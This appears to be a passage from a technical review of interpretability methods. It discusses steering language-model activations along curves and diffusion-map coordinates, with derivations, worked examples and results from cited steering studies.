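None of the benchmark comparisons covered here includes a diffusion map. Bhalla and colleagues cite the method but do not run it, and the MIB and SAEBench tables list PCA as the classical baseline. One reason may be that these benchmarks edit a component and then put the activation back into the model, and a diffusion map has no built-in way to do that.

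### Steering along a curve

Steering along a diffusion coordinate can mean following a curve, so it helps to know first whether a curve works better than a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with a series of points between two answers, along either the curve or a straight line.

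Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle it sometimes went to unrelated words.

To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* was −log Σ √(*p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>*), which is 0 when *p* and *q* are identical. The first two columns of figures show how far the steered outputs deviated from the second curve, accumulated over the path. The last two show how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve.

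| Task | Straying, straight line | Straying, curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Correlation, distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with straight lines. The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

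This is good evidence that the model uses these curves, but it overstates the practical gain in two ways. First, both paths end at the same activation, so the curve helps only with intermediate values, and someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains nothing from it. Second, the curve passes through the averages for the days in between, which the straight line skips, so a path made of short straight lines from each day to the next might do nearly as well. Bhalla and colleagues steered along straight segments between successive averages, and the outputs changed smoothly.

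The curve also depends on labels, because the researchers needed to know each prompt's answer to compute the averages. A label-free version would need another way to order the activations, and a diffusion coordinate could provide one.

### From a diffusion coordinate back to an activation

PCA and SAEs return directions, which a researcher can add to an activation. A diffusion coordinate is a list of numbers, one per recorded activation, and no single direction in activation space increases it everywhere. If the activations form a ring, for example, the direction that leads further around it is different at every point.

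The Nyström extension offers a local direction, because it defines the coordinate for any activation *h* and so has a gradient. Write *k<sub>i</sub>* = exp(−‖*h* − *h<sub>i</sub>*‖²/*ε*) for the similarity to original activation *i*. The probability of stepping there is *p<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>k<sub>j</sub>*, where *w<sub>i</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−*α*</sup> is the density correction. As *h* moves, the similarity changes at the rate

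∇*k<sub>i</sub>* = (2/*ε*) (*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h*) *k<sub>i</sub>*.

Applying the quotient rule to *p<sub>i</sub>* gives

∇*p<sub>i</sub>* = (2/*ε*) *p<sub>i</sub>* (*h<sub>i</sub>* − *m*), with *m* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>h<sub>j</sub>*,

where *m* is the weighted average of the neighbours. The coordinate is *ψ(h)* = (1/*λ*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* *ψ(i)*, so

∇*ψ(h)* = (2/*ελ*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* *ψ(i)* (*h<sub>i</sub>* − *m*).

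The sum is the covariance, among the neighbours of *h*, between the coordinate and the position in activation space. This is closely related to the usual steering vector. If a share *s* of the neighbours has coordinate *a* and the rest have coordinate *b*, the sum equals *s*(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*) times the difference between the two groups' means. So the gradient is a local difference of means, with the diffusion coordinate in place of labels. (A kernel whose bandwidth varies with *h* adds further terms.)

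The gradient can point off the manifold. Suppose twelve points lie on a ring of radius 1, the coordinate is cos *θ*, and each point and its two neighbours have equal weight. At 90°, the gradient points along the ring. At 0°, where the coordinate is highest, the neighbours' contributions along the ring cancel, so the gradient points straight outwards and is about 42 times smaller than at 90°. If a researcher rescales every step to the same length, the step at 0° would push the activation away from anything the model normally produces.

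Clusters cause a different problem, because the gradient can be close to zero inside them. In the two parallel rows of points, 3 apart with *ε* = 1, the first coordinate is about 1 in one row and −1 in the other. Its gradient is 3.0 halfway between the rows but only 0.0015 at a point in the middle of a row, where nearly all the neighbours have the same value. In real data, an accidental slope within a cluster could easily be larger than that and push the activation in an irrelevant direction.

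The gradient also contains noise because it is built from differences between whole activations. In the earlier example with 4,096 entries, the total noise variance was 10.24 and the variable of interest had a standard deviation of 0.5. If 50 neighbours contribute equally and their coordinates follow the variable exactly, noise makes up about 45% of the gradient's squared length. With 1,000 neighbours, noise makes up about 4%, but the neighbours are likely to cover a larger and more curved region.

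Another way to get from diffusion coordinates back to activations is to interpolate between recorded activations. Let *g(c)* be the average of the original activations whose diffusion coordinates are close to *c*. To move an activation from *c* to *c′*, we add *g(c′)* − *g(c)*. This keeps most of what is specific to the text, whereas replacing the activation with *g(c′)* would erase it. Repeating this for a series of values of *c′* gives a label-free counterpart of the curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted.

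The averages should use all the coordinates that belong together. On the ring, cos *θ* is 0 at both 90° and 270°, so averaging the points where it is 0 gives the centre of the ring. Even with both coordinates, averages fall slightly inside the curve. For example, averaging a point with its two neighbours on the ring of twelve gives a radius of 0.91. The results from *From Directions to Regions* are encouraging because that method also steers towards averages of real activations. Moving an activation part of the way to a region's centre scored better than SAE features in most settings, on a measure combining fluency with relevance to the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the median score roughly doubled, although a written instruction in the prompt scored higher still.

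The third option is a trained decoder, a network that takes diffusion coordinates and outputs an activation. If it is trained to minimize squared error, the best it can do is output the average activation for those coordinates, so it has the same weaknesses as interpolation but gives smoother results. It can't restore information that the coordinates left out, so again it is safer to add a difference than to replace the whole activation.

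A model like that of Luo and colleagues could then correct the result. They mix a steered activation half and half with noise and let their network remove the noise in 20 steps, which pulls the activation back towards realistic values. For 500 SAE directions in Llama 8B, this improved fluency at the same strength of steering. But the correction slightly alters even unsteered activations. Replacing the original activations with the altered ones raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE's reconstructions. The correction might also undo part of the steering, so an experimenter should recompute the diffusion coordinate afterwards.

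None of the diffusion-map studies described earlier steered a language model along a coordinate, so we don't know which of these approaches works best, or whether any would work better than a difference of means.

### Running the map on part of an activation

Many of these difficulties come from running a diffusion map on everything an activation contains. One could first use an SAE to find a group of features that fire together or exclude one another, then run the diffusion map on only that part of the activations. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of displaying the days and colours, using three features for each. Projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the features' directions preserved the shapes better than the other methods, including using the features' strengths as coordinates.

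Projecting onto three dimensions reduces the noise variance in the example from 10.24 to 0.0075, and a few thousand activations are enough to cover a curve or a surface. The gradient also stays within those three dimensions. Huang and Hahn's method finds subspaces by a fixed rule, and these could serve the same purpose. But if superposition makes other features overlap with a subspace, some of those features' variation will remain in the projection.

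A second option is to map the features themselves, linking two if they often fire on the same text. If features for neighbouring months overlap, the first two coordinates could arrange the months in a circle. Each feature has a direction, so multiplying each direction by the feature's coordinate and adding the results would also give a direction to steer along. This only works if the features overlap. A random walk can't have negative links, and if each month's feature excludes all the others equally, the couplings contain no information about the months' order.

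Either way, somebody still has to choose the SAE, its training text, the number of active features and the rule for grouping them. The leading axis also loses much of its meaning, because it is now the main axis of a part that somebody selected. With 500 groups and three coordinates each, there are 1,500 candidate axes. A researcher who shows the four most striking maps may well have found real structure, but hasn't shown that it is one of the model's main axes of variation. Readers could judge this better if the researcher reported every group, along with maps of randomly chosen groups of the same size.
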